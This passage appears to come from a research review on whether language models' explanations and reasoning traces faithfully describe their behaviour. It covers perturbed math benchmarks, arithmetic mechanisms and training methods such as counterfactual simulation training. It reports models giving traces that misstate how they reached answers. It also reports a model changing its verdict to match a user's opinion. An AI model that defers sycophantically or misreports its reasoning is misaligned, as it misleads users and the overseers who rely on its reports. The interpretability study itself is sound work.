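Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the numbers were larger across the benchmark. They retested 20 open models and found a statistically significant change in accuracy for only eight. When they allowed for the size of the numbers, the change remained significant for only four. Their comparison used only 100 original problems and could easily have missed a modest drop, so the results don't show that the other models were unaffected. But a lower score on larger numbers is weak evidence of a faulty method, because arithmetic errors would have the same effect.

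*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the irrelevant-clause test in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, then a leading model. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their clauses, so Opus wrote 945 new ones. With all of them included, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant. On those, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

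The post concludes that the models reasonably treated ambiguous information as relevant. This is convincing for some clauses, such as one about three of a player's baskets later being reclassified as two-pointers. But the filter also removed a clause about how much the same bags weighed last season, which a careful reader would ignore. A language model that is prone to using a clause may also be more likely to call it ambiguous, so the filter could have removed some of the best tests. However, when a second auditor kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. The results show that these models can ignore plainly irrelevant facts, but leave some doubt about whether they can ignore facts that seem relevant, like the small kiwis.

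Better controls can separate the effect of an irrelevant clause from that of a longer question. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, wrote their own distracting clauses and matched them with neutral ones of the same length that contained the same numbers. They then examined the internals of Llama 3.3 70B, an open Meta model, and traced the failures to the stage where it plans which operations to perform. Strengthening certain components at that stage corrected about half of the failures. This is evidence of a planning error in that model, which no one could have told apart from an arithmetic error by looking only at the answers.

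### Whether the stated method changes with the problem

A model that fails on a method-breaking variant may have reused the old method or tried a new one unsuccessfully. To tell these cases apart, *SHAPE of Thinking* (Song, Song and colleagues, August 2026) examined models' traces on the 115 MATH-Perturb problems that came from MATH's test set, each in its original, simple and hard versions.

A language model divided each trace into steps and labeled them with eleven families of *heuristics*, or general problem-solving moves. These include splitting a problem into cases, working backward from the goal, trying particular numbers and checking a result. Routine calculation got a separate label. The researchers compared several models' labels with human labels on 48 traces. Grok 4.1 Fast, which they chose for this experiment, agreed best with the human labels, scoring 77% on F1, a measure that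 penalizes both missed and wrongly added labels.

For each trace, they calculated the share of heuristic labels that belonged to each family. They then measured how far these shares differed between the original and a variant, using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

*D* = ½ Σ *u*(*h*) log₂(*u*(*h*) / *m*(*h*)) + ½ Σ *v*(*h*) log₂(*v*(*h*) / *m*(*h*)).

Here *u*(*h*) and *v*(*h*) are the shares of family *h* in the two traces, *m*(*h*) is their average, and the sums run over the eleven families. The result is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if the traces have no heuristic in common. A change from an even split between two heuristics to a split of 73% and 27% would score about 0.04, and a change to 79% and 21% would score about 0.07.

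| Model | Accuracy, simple | Accuracy, hard | Shift, simple | Shift, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 94.0% | 84.0% | 0.043 | 0.066 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0% | 76.0% | 0.047 | 0.070 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 95.0% | 71.0% | 0.049 | 0.072 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 94.0% | 76.0% | 0.041 | 0.065 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 31.3% | 0.152 | 0.253 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.6% | 40.9% | 0.197 | 0.231 |

All six models did worse on the hard versions, yet their mix of heuristics shifted further from the one they used on the original problems than it did on the simple versions. The difference was already present in the first five steps. Song and colleagues checked four models with a second labeling model and found the same result. They conclude that a drop in accuracy doesn't establish that a model kept using the same heuristics, though they accept that a model may sometimes reuse one inappropriately.

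These averages combine correct and incorrect answers, so they can't show whether answers with a changed stated approach were more often correct. The four stronger models solved 71% to 84% of the hard versions. Their correct solutions could account for the whole extra shift, and their failed ones could have kept to the old method, as Huang and colleagues suspected.

That explanation works less well for Qwen2.5-7B, which solved only 31% of the hard versions. If its failed attempts had shifted no more than its attempts at simple versions, its correct ones would have had to shift by about 0.47 on average, so some of the failed attempts probably changed too. Comparing the shift in correct and failed attempts at the same hard problem would show this directly.

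The labels are also too broad to identify a particular method. In the seating problem, one solution counts blocks of neighbors and another counts ordered choices. Both could get the same labels, even though one gives 1/12 and the other 1/36. A model could also keep the old method and take more steps to check it, which would change the mix of labels but not how the model got the answer. Song and colleagues do not claim that the traces are faithful.

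At least one small model from 2026 also does worse on the hard versions than on the simple ones. Before any extra training by Song and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B averaged 75.5% on the simple versions and 57.5% on the hard ones. They also trained models to name a heuristic before each major step and explain why it applied. This raised average accuracy by 1.1 to 7.0 points over training that asked only for a plan. The higher accuracy doesn't show that the models followed the heuristics they named.

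### Turning a harder problem into a test of the explanation

The hard versions in MATH-Perturb require more advanced skills by design, so a model can fail them without having used the old method. Huang and colleagues also found ordinary mistakes, such as faulty algebra, missed cases and gaps in knowledge. None of the studies of altered problems described here predicted how a model would handle the variant from the method it claimed to have used on the original. To test a stated strategy, a researcher would have to make that prediction and account for the variant's greater difficulty.

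Predictions should be based on the model's own trace on the original problem, because the model may not have used the textbook solution. It could solve the seating problem by counting ordered choices from the start. Each of the ten blocks can appear in six orders, which gives 60/720 = 1/12. On the hard version, the model only has to replace 60 with 20. An edit that breaks the published solution may therefore leave the model's claimed method intact.

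The researcher then computes what the claimed method gives on the variant. "Count the blocks of three neighbors and divide by the number of groups" gives 1/12. "Divide the favorable outcomes by all the outcomes" is too general to predict that error, because following it correctly gives 1/36. As on the balance scale, the wrong answers are informative. If most of them are 1/12, that suggests the model carried the old method over, while a scatter of other fractions suggests the problem is just too hard.

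A correct answer is harder to interpret. A model may have counted blocks on the original problem, then noticed that order mattered in the variant and switched methods, so answering 1/36 does not show that its account of the original is false. The explanation can predict this switch only if it includes the conditions under which the method works. "This works because the order of the three people doesn't matter" predicts that the model will switch, while "this works for any question about three neighbors" predicts 1/12. If the trace gives no condition, the researcher can ask for one in a separate conversation.

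To match difficulty, the researcher can write a problem that needs the same new reasoning but doesn't resemble the original. Suppose a machine lights three different lamps at random from a ring of ten, one after another. How likely is it that the second lamp is next to the first and the third is next to the second? The second lamp has a 2/9 chance of being next to the first, and the third then has a 1/8 chance of being the second lamp's other neighbor, so the answer is again 1/36.

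If a model solves the lamp problem in 90% of runs but the seating variant in only 50%, the difficulty of the reasoning is unlikely to explain the failures. If it solves both in 50% of runs, the variant's resemblance to the familiar problem is probably not the cause. The lamp problem may still resemble other familiar questions about neighbors in a ring, so several such problems in different settings would give a fairer comparison than one.

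## Training models to give explanations that predict their behavior

Most of the studies so far tested a model's explanations without trying to change them. Researchers can also use the same prediction tests to train a model, by rewarding explanations that let a predictor work out the model's answers. They don't need to know the model's actual strategy to do this.

### Rewarding traces that help a predictor

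*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) applies this idea to traces. The method, CST, starts with pairs of inputs. In the cue setting, the first input is a two-option question with a cue, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, and the second is the same question without the cue. In the general setting, a language model writes a related question, for example by asking for the least of something instead of the most. In this setting, Hase and Potts look for questions on which the model and the predictor disagree about the right answer, so that the predictor can't succeed by giving its own answer.

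The model answers both inputs. Another language model predicts its answer to the second input, once with the trace from the first input and once without it. If the prediction made with the trace is right, the trace counts as faithful.

When no trace for an input leads to a correct prediction, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the trace, making up to ten attempts until the predictor succeeds. In the cue setting, the rewritten trace states outright that the cue influenced the answer. Training then makes the model more likely to write traces that worked and less likely to write traces that failed, by reducing

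*L* = −*R* log *p*(*t*⁺) − 0.4 × *R* log(1 − *p*(*t*⁻)).

Here *p*(*t*⁺) is the probability that the model writes a successful trace and its answer, and *p*(*t*⁻) is the same probability for a failed one. The formula omits a tiny constant that prevents numerical errors. The weight *R* is 5 when adding the trace changed the prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The cycle runs for up to six rounds, with new traces in each.

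In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving, and adds that they think the answer is no. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b answers "no" when the user gives this opinion and "yes" when they don't. In its original trace, the model noted the user's opinion but justified "no" by saying that the offense was minor. After training, it argued for "yes", then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered "no". A predictor who reads this can tell that the model would have answered "yes" if the user had given no opinion.

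CST only rewards a trace that lets the predictor work out whether the model deferred to the user, so it doesn't penalize the model for deferring.

Rewriting was also much faster than ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several traces and learns from those that succeed. Training with rewriting reached a good score in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average trace from 137 words to 187, while rewriting barely changed it.

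### Large gains for cues and small gains elsewhere

Accuracy is a poor measure in the cue setting because most cues leave the answer unchanged. If a cue changes 16% of answers, a predictor that always expects no change is right 84% of the time but never detects the cue's influence. Hase and Potts therefore use the *G-mean*:

G-mean = √(recall × specificity).

*Recall* is the share of influential cues that the predictor detects, and *specificity* is the share of cues without influence that it correctly identifies. A predictor that always predicts no change has a recall of 0, and one that always predicts a change has a specificity of 0, so both have a G-mean of 0.

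On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence implies another, training raised recall from 12% to 87%, while the predictor wrongly attributed the answer to the cue in under 3% of the other cases. If that rate is taken as exactly 3%, the G-mean rose from √(0.12 × 0.97) ≈ 0.34 to √(0.87 × 0.97) ≈ 0.92. This increase of about 58 points doesn't fit well with the paper's summary, which gives gains of 31 to 48 points across four datasets, including SNLI, though the improvement is large either way. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the G-mean rose by about 35 points.

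The improvement carried over to new subjects and to cues the model had not seen in training. A smaller model trained on MMLU questions improved from 25% to 72% on medical exam questions. Describing the prediction test to Qwen3-235B in the prompt raised its G-mean by only 11 points, compared with 36 for training.

The method mostly failed on *dissuading cues*, which give evidence against an answer, such as a fake programming comment that marks an option as "INCORRECT". When Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B on four of these cues, its G-mean on new questions with the same cues rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for ordinary cues. The dissuading cues changed nearly as many answers (18% versus 22%), and the model learned its training examples perfectly, so it seems to have memorized them without learning to report this kind of influence. The researchers suggest this happened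 because language models handle negation poorly, but they did not establish the cause.

In the general setting, training improved prediction accuracy by at most about 2 points, and not at all on MMLU. Training on cues did not improve results on general variants, or vice versa. Therefore, a model that has learned to report deferring to a professor has not learned to describe its reasoning more faithfully in general.

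The gains may be small partly because the model can't tell what the next question will change. Hase and Potts tested this by moving the cue from the first input to the second, so the model had to describe in advance how a cue would affect it. The trained model could only guess which cue to discuss. If its trace discussed an answer key but the second input contained a professor's opinion, the trace didn't help the predictor. General variants can change almost anything, so they may pose the same problem.

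### Better explanations or more regular behavior

A model can become more predictable because its explanations describe its behavior more accurately or because its behavior becomes more regular. In the second case, a predictor does better whatever the explanation contains.

The predictor that doesn't see the trace helps to separate these. Since accuracy with the trace (*A*₁) is accuracy without it (*A*₀) plus the simulatability gain,

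change in *A*₁ = change in *A*₀ + change in gain.

Suppose training raises *A*₁ from 75% to 80%. If *A*₀ stays at 73%, the gain has grown from 2 points to 7, and the traces have become more informative. If *A*₀ rises from 73% to 78%, the gain is still 2 points, so the model has become easier to predict but its traces are no more informative than before.

Both patterns occurred in the general setting. The gain grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3.0 on ETHICS-justice, which tests whether a reason justifies a claim. The traces therefore improved, but only slightly. On ETHICS-commonsense (moral judgments of everyday conduct) and MMLU-Pro-Law (legal questions), the predictor without the trace also improved. Hase and Potts conclude that the better predictions on these two datasets came from the model's answers, not its traces. Reporting only accuracy with the trace would have made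 the explanations appear to improve on all four datasets.

An example from SNLI shows what a better trace might look like. In the premise, a man with a backpack looks at white objects on the ground, and the model must decide whether this implies that he is hiking. Before training, gpt-oss-120b answered no, writing that he might be on a street. In the variant, the man stands on a mountain trail, so the predictor expected the answer to change, but it did not. After training, the model wrote that the man could be standing and looking at something. This reason still applies on a mountain trail, and the predictor correctly expected the same answer. This is only one case, and the earlier trace may have mentioned the street just as an example.

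In the cue setting, predictions without the trace stayed about as accurate as before, so the traces account for the improvement. But training could easily have changed the model's behavior even in this setting. A trace can correct only a prediction that would otherwise be wrong, and such predictions are usually wrong because the cue changed the model's answer. Giving extra weight to traces that correct predictions therefore rewards the model for following the cue as well as for reporting that it did so. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 because it kept the influence of cues roughly constant, and they warn that a higher weight can increase that influence.

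Comparing predictions made with and without the explanation also misses one kind of change in behavior. Suppose a model states that all birds can fly but answers that penguins can't. Training could correct the explanation to "most birds can fly, but penguins can't", or it could teach the model to answer that penguins can fly. If it teaches the wrong answer, a predictor who sees the explanation will correctly expect that answer, while one who doesn't will expect the model to say that penguins can't fly. The gain from seeing the explanation grows, even though the explanation hasn't changed and the model has become worse at answering questions about penguins.

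To detect this, a researcher has to compare the model's answers to the variants before and after training. Hase and Potts tried to keep these answers stable by also training the model on its own responses to some of the second inputs. They did this for 80% of those inputs in the cue setting but only 20% in the general setting, where it is less clear from their results what changed.

### Teaching a model to answer as its explanation implies

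An earlier method, from *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024), deliberately changes the answers to match the explanations. It starts with a question and an explanation, such as "Can sparrows fly?" and "all birds can fly". GPT-4 writes a related question that the explanation answers, such as "Can penguins fly?" Claude 2, an old Anthropic model, then answers in line with the explanation, "all birds can fly so penguins can fly". The researchers train a model on many such answers. This can teach the model to make mistakes that its explanations imply, such as saying that penguins can fly.

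They trained LLaMA 2 13B and measured simulation precision, which they call consistency. It rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on average over the four datasets used in training, and from 76.1% to 79.4% on related questions from seven other datasets. The paper reports these as relative improvements of 10.0% and 4.5%.

Two of the paper's examples show that training can improve the match between a model's explanation and its answers to related questions by changing either one. When asked whether there would be a fourth season of the television series *The Flash*, the original model explained that shows are typically cancelled after three seasons. None of its answers to related questions fitted this sweeping claim, and training led it to give a more precise explanation. When asked whether the film *Age of Ultron* came out after *Winter Soldier*, the model gave the same release dates, 2015 and 2014, before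 and after training. The share of related answers that fitted this explanation rose from 6% to 95% because training changed those answers.

The average scores combine both causes, and the study didn't test a predictor that hadn't seen the explanation, which would have helped separate them. Greater accuracy could also have made the model easier to predict. Average accuracy on the seven other datasets rose from 66.5% to 68.8%. But on three of them, accuracy fell by about 3 to 4 points while consistency rose by about the same amount, so greater accuracy can't explain all of the gain in consistency.

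When LLaMA 2 generated its own training data for one dataset, consistency improved by 4.4% in relative terms and accuracy fell by 5.4%. Someone who needs to anticipate a system's mistakes might accept that trade-off. For a benchmark, it would mean the model had become easier to explain partly because training had changed its behavior.

### Asking a model what an edit would do

A third approach trains the model to make the predictions itself. *Would this change your answer?* uses CHIVE, its system for finding the causes of unexpected behavior, to produce training examples in two formats. In the first, the model sees its own conversation and answers yes or no to whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed its behavior. In the second, it explains the behavior in its own words.

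They trained Qwen3-8B on investigations run by Claude Opus, a much stronger model, so any improvement might come from imitating Opus. For this reason, they also had a large model, Qwen3.5-397B, investigate itself and trained it on the results.

Training on yes/no predictions improved both models' predictions on new conversations, including some from a different source. Both models also became better at judging whether removing a cue would change their answer, although the training had not targeted cues. This is broader transfer than Hase and Potts found, but the task was easier in that the question named the cue and the model only had to judge its effect. A model trained with CST has to mention the cue without being asked.

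Open-ended explanations, which have to identify the cause, improved much less. Training raised Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy in attributing its answers to cues from 0.59 to 0.68, but did not improve Qwen3-8B's. On other behavior, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they described specific edits and confidently stated effects that were often wrong.

The yes/no training doesn't seem to have given the models special insight into themselves either. On the new conversations, they predicted the effects of edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same text. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. The models apparently learned facts about how a model behaves, which another model could learn equally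 well.

### Whether explanations follow later changes in behavior

Training data of this kind describes the model as it was when the researchers ran their experiments. If training then changes the model's behavior, a model that learned the data perfectly would accurately describe how it behaved before the training.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues tested whether this happens in *Introspective Coupling* (2026). They ran Qwen3-8B on questions with and without a cue, then trained it to state whether removing the cue would change its answer, and what the new answer would be. They penalized the model for departing from its original answers, but its answers still shifted somewhat. They then ran the trained model again and compared its explanations with both its old and new behavior.

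Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it. The training data would then include the explanation that removing the hint changes the answer to B. After training, the model might answer B both times. It would still report a change if it had only memorized the training data, but it would report no change if its explanations matched its new behavior.

The explanations matched the new behavior better than the old, even though all the training data described the old behavior. On MMLU questions with hints, the match was about 88% with the new behavior and 78.5% with the old. Where the two behaviors differed, the explanations agreed with the new one 79% of the time. That agreement was 82% for verdicts on personal disputes and 63% for refusals of requests. Without the penalty, the behavior shifted much further, and the explanations matched the old behavior better than the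 new.

Again, the new behavior might have been easier to explain, so Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B on the trained model's answers and explanations. The copy's explanations matched the trained model's behavior 78.5% of the time, no more often than the trained model's explanations had matched the original behavior. The new behavior was therefore no easier to learn, and the trained model explained its own behavior better than the copy did.

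Part of this advantage may come from the format, which requires the explanation to include the answer the model would give without the cue. The model can find this by answering the question, whereas an outsider has to guess. This may also be why the CHIVE experiments, which asked only for yes or no, found no similar advantage.

The explanations and behavior could also match because the behavior shifted to fit the explanations. A further experiment makes this less likely to account for the whole match. Alongside the usual explanation training, the researchers taught the model answers to nonsense questions, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen", without giving it any explanations for them. Its explanations on these questions were still 90.5% accurate. A model without the extra training explained the new behavior no better than chance, but this result is less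 impressive than it sounds because that model had never learned the answers it was supposed to name.

More realistic additions led to the same conclusion. In one test, the researchers added warm, empathetic conversations of a kind known to make models more sycophantic. In another, they added blunt refusals of harmful requests. Both additions changed the behavior, and the explanations matched the new behavior better than the original. If this holds more widely, developers could explain a model's behavior once and still get usable reports after further training.

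When Guo and colleagues copied internal activations from one prompt to another in the model trained with the penalty, the copies that shifted the answer also tended to shift the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the original model. The model trained with the penalty therefore seems to reuse some of the computation behind its answers when it explains them.

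It is less clear when explanations will keep up with changes in the model's behavior. In one experiment, they kept up only when at least about 70% of the training explanations agreed with the model's current behavior. But in another, a faster learning rate made the behavior shift further from the training data, and the explanations also shifted further toward the new behavior. Guo and colleagues present this result as evidence against their own account of the cause.

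The study also trained and tested each model on a single kind of task. The explanations had a fixed form and were about a cue already identified in the question. A model trained this way can report that removing a hint would change its answer to B, but the study did not test whether it could describe how it would reach B.

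## Whether matching behavior shows a matching internal process

A model that correctly reports what it would answer may still misdescribe how it gets there. The same problem arises when a predictor works out the answers from the model's explanation. How much a run of correct predictions proves depends on what the researcher wants to claim:

1. The model gives the answers that the stated strategy predicts on the items tested.
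2. It would do so on all relevant items, including those nobody has tested.
3. It computes its answers by following the stated strategy.

Suppose a model answers 95 to 36 + 59, says that it carried the one, and then gets 1,000 random five-digit sums right. Its answers match the stated strategy on the tested sums. This makes it more likely that its answers would match on all five-digit sums, but a model that got 0.3% of them wrong would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score on the 1,000 tested.

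The failures may also be on items that a random sample rarely includes. In 77778 + 22222, the carry from the units column passes through every other column. This happens only when the units total at least 10 and each of the other four columns totals exactly 9, as in about one in 22,000 random sums. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) describes a small addition network that failed on rare sums of this kind.

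Testing more items narrows that gap, although no finite test can exclude an exception as arbitrary as "zyrpluk". But more items can't show that a model follows the strategy, because a model that answered every possible sum correctly would match the predictions of every correct method, including carrying. Conversely, a model that carries will fail to match some predictions if it makes mistakes or uses another method on some sums.

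### What happens inside a model that adds

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimated the total at about 92. The other computed the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The researchers found the same paths in a conversation where the model later said it had carried the one. It correctly explained that 6 and 9 give a final 5, but the tracing showed no step where it carried a 1 and added it to 3 and 5. The last-digit path also worked outside plain arithmetic. In one text, the model used it to predict that a journal article had appeared in 1995. Replacing the entry for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction to 1998.

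In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already found something similar in four open models, including Llama 3 8B. For 226 − 68, one neuron, a single unit of the network, responds because the result lies between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as whether the first number is even. Each slightly raises the score of the correct answer, 158, and together they make the model choose it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

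About 200 neurons per layer were enough to reproduce most of Llama's correct arithmetic, and 91% of those neurons fitted at least one recognizable pattern. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fitted it by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy less on other problems. This is good evidence that the patterns contribute to the answers. However, Nikankin and colleagues defined the patterns themselves. They also studied models that read a number such as 226 as a single unit, and they acknowledge that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

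Other studies describe the mechanism differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports largely separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds, with carries probably handled elsewhere, which is closer to column addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark report in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by a procedure resembling the movement of clock hands. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers. The model also uses this module to work out that six months after August is February.

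These accounts may be compatible, since a researcher can describe the same network neuron by neuron or as a geometric operation on whole numbers. If so, an explanation could be right at one level and wrong at another. "I added the last digits separately" is a fair summary of part of what Haiku did, but it leaves out how the network stored and combined the digits.

The evidence against the carrying account is also not conclusive. Dalton (2026, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*) calls the Haiku results suggestive and says that, as far as he knows, nobody has established that any reasoning model uses a conventional algorithm, meaning an explicit procedure that ordinary software could run.

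### Sums that could separate the methods

Only errors can distinguish carrying from Haiku's two paths, one of which estimates the total while the other computes the exact last digit. The most obvious error, forgetting the carry, doesn't distinguish them. Forgetting the carry in 36 + 59 gives 85, but the two paths would also give 85 if the estimate were far enough below 95, because the answer would still end in 5.

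A better test also includes 31 + 64, which equals 95 too but requires no carry. A model that carries but sometimes drops the carry should get this sum right. A model that relies on an unreliable rough total should miss it about as often as it misses 36 + 59, and its wrong answers should include 105 as well as 85. Errors of exactly ten on sums without a carry would therefore be evidence against the explanation that the model carries, unless the model also tends to add unnecessary carries.

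Modern models make few mistakes on two-digit sums, so a practical test needs longer ones. The model must also answer without writing out its working, so that it produces the leftmost digit first and has to anticipate any carry from the columns to the right. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that models look only one column ahead. With two numbers, this is enough to determine the carry unless the next column totals 9, in which case the carry depends on columns further right. With three numbers, the carry is uncertain when the next column totals 8, 9, 18 or 19. In the paper's tests, accuracy fell at the rate this heuristic predicts, although models did somewhat worse than predicted when adding 8 to 11 numbers.

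Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose a different method, in which the model estimates a continuous quantity and rounds it down to get the carry. For the column at position *p*, the quantity is

Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1000 + …,

where *r*₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, *r*₂ the total in the one after that, and so on. Rounding the exact value of Φ down always gives the correct carry. If the model's estimate contains random noise with standard deviation *σ*, the chance of a wrong carry is

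*Q*(*δ*/*σ*) + *Q*((1 − *δ*)/*σ*),

where *δ* is the fractional part of Φ and *Q*(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. Errors should then be common when Φ is close to a whole number and rare when it is near a half.

Three sums show how these proposals differ. In each, the hundreds digit needs a carry of 1. The last three columns give each method's predictions for that digit:

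| Sum | Tens total | Units total | Φ | Carrying, with occasional dropped carries | Looking one column ahead | Noisy estimate of Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 371 + 481 = 852 | 15 | 2 | 1.52 | rarely wrong | right | right |
| 351 + 451 = 802 | 10 | 2 | 1.02 | rarely wrong | right | often wrong |
| 346 + 456 = 802 | 9 | 12 | 1.02 | wrong about twice as often | has to guess | often wrong |

The last sum needs two carries in a row, so a model that drops carries at a fixed rate has two chances to go wrong. The wrong answers should also differ, because forgetting the carry from the units gives 792, while misjudging only the carry into the hundreds gives 702.

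Wen and colleagues estimated *σ* at about 0.05 for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, when it added three ten-digit numbers. At that noise level, the formula gives an error rate of about 34% when Φ is 1.02 and almost zero when Φ is 1.52. The noise is probably lower for sums as short as those in the table, so a researcher should put the same column patterns inside longer sums.

Across 10,000 of the long sums, off-by-one errors did peak near whole-number values of Φ, and the formula fitted the error rates fairly well (*R*² = 0.80). A model that dropped carries at a constant rate would not produce this pattern. However, in many sums with Φ near a whole number, the next column doesn't settle the carry, so a model that looked one column ahead would produce some of the same peaks. Comparing sums like 351 + 451 and 346 + 456 would distinguish the two explanations, but the published error curve combines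 both kinds of sum.

Error rates can also reveal that a model has no single method. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a formula for how accuracy changes with the length of the numbers. The formula fitted a Gemini Flash model and a DeepSeek model, but failed completely for a Gemini Pro model. When the prompt forced Gemini Pro to split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed procedure, the formula fitted. The paper suggests that Gemini Pro normally uses different algorithms for different lengths. This is plausible, though a poor fit can't identify which algorithms it used. If the suggestion is right, an accurate account of how the model solved a four-digit sum may not apply to an eight-digit one.

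*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) mentions another test, which is to swap the two numbers. It cites experiments in which models that were good at ordinary addition gave different answers after the swap. None of the three methods in the table depends on the order of the numbers, so a repeatable difference between *A* + *B* and *B* + *A* would show that none of them fully describes how the model adds.

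Behavior alone could refute the claim that a model adds by carrying, but it could support that claim only against the alternatives someone had thought to test. Even if the model's errors looked exactly like dropped carries, it might compute each carry by a method that isn't taught in school.

### Why internal evidence needs the same care

Looking inside the network raises a similar problem. Dalton trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a value from a model's activations, on the open model Olmo-3-7B. The probes could recover the carries, which might suggest that the model adds by carrying. Dalton then tried to change the carry inside the network, using 64 pairs of sums in which a different carry should change only one digit of the answer. One method produced the whole predicted answer in 12.5% of cases in the fully trained model. Another, which copied activations from one sum to the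 other, never produced it.

A probe can therefore find information that the model does not use, or does not use in that form. Dalton notes that the interventions may also have failed because they targeted the wrong places or because the model represents the carry across many components.

Wen and colleagues had more success in Qwen3-4B. They pushed activations in the last layer from the average for "answer 4, carry 1" toward the average for "answer 5, carry 2", and the answer changed from 4 to 5. Sums with Φ close to a threshold needed a smaller push, as their theory predicts. But the two averages differ in the answer as well as the carry, so the push may have promoted the digit 5 directly. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, had the same problem. The apparent carry in a Llama model was probably the tens digit of the answer, because the two were perfectly correlated in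 the test sums.

Claims about a model's internals, like claims about its behavior, therefore need to be tested on items for which competing explanations predict different results. Internal evidence doesn't automatically improve predictions, as the CHIVE experiments showed when predictors were given tools for reading activations.

### Whether consistency counts as faithfulness

Researchers disagree about what to call an explanation that passes a behavioral test. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many tests of faithfulness assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. But identical predictions don't prove identical reasoning, since different methods of addition can give the same answers. Different predictions are better evidence of different reasoning. If a model's answers keep differing from those its stated strategy would give, and slips or missing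 knowledge can't explain the difference, then the model isn't using that strategy.

Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that such tests measure *self-consistency*, the agreement of a model's outputs with one another, rather than faithfulness. This is true of the model that says it carried the one, because all its outputs in the test could be consistent with carrying even if it computed the sum another way. According to Mayne and colleagues, Parcalabescu and Frank propose comparing which parts of the input mattered for the answer with which parts mattered for the explanation. That comparison uses more information than the final answers alone, but it might not detect a false claim of carrying either. All four digits of 36 + 59 affect the answer, and all four would probably affect the false explanation too.

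Their objection has less force when an explanation is itself a claim about outputs. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) tests explanations of this kind. In its example, Llama 2 70B classifies a job applicant as a poor fit for a software engineering post. When prompted for a small edit that would reverse the decision, it changes the applicant's biology degree to one in computer science. Given the edited résumé in a new conversation, the model answers "yes". This answer confirms the explanation, which was a claim that the edit would change the model's output.

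The test does not show why the model rejected the original résumé. Adding ten years of programming experience might also have reversed the decision, in which case the degree was only one of several things that could have changed it. Madsen and colleagues also note that a model could pass without special access to its own workings if it imitated human behavior well enough both when judging résumés and when editing them. They still count such an explanation as faithful. Under the stricter definition, it would only be an accurate prediction based on how people usually judge résumés.

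An explanation can be perfectly consistent with a model's behavior and still contain almost no information. In another test by Madsen and colleagues, the model blacks out the words it needs to classify a text, and the explanation passes if the model can no longer classify what remains. A model could pass by blacking out the whole text, though they did not see models do this.

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. They compare a model's explanation to the simple formulas that methods such as LIME fit to a complicated system. Such a formula is useful if it predicts what the system does near a given input, even though the system doesn't compute its output that way. This standard is reasonable for many uses, but meeting it supports only claims about how the model behaves on nearby inputs,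 not about the steps inside the network.

If faithful explanations help prediction, then an explanation that doesn't help is suspect, but one that does help isn't necessarily faithful. In the same study, most of the gain in prediction remained when another model's explanation replaced the original.

Easy arithmetic is an exception even to Mayne and colleagues' claim that a true explanation improves prediction. Someone who can add will predict "85" for 47 + 38 without reading any explanation, so a true account of the model's method can't improve the prediction. When accuracy without the explanation is already 100%, normalized simulatability gain is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Mayne and colleagues criticize tests based on planted cues because newer models often ignore the cues, leaving nothing to measure. Their own measure also leaves nothing to measure when a model makes no mistakes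 and everyone knows the right answers.

The explanation becomes useful for prediction again when the model makes mistakes. An observer who knew that the model combines a rough total with an exact last digit could predict that its wrong answers will be off by ten. An observer who believed that the model carries digits would expect such errors only on sums with carries. Mayne and colleagues' principle therefore works best on items where knowing the correct answer isn't enough to predict the model's answer. If an explanation improves predictions on these items, that is evidence that it is faithful, and the evidence is stronger when more of the rival accounts would lead to a different prediction.

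### Editing the trace instead of the item

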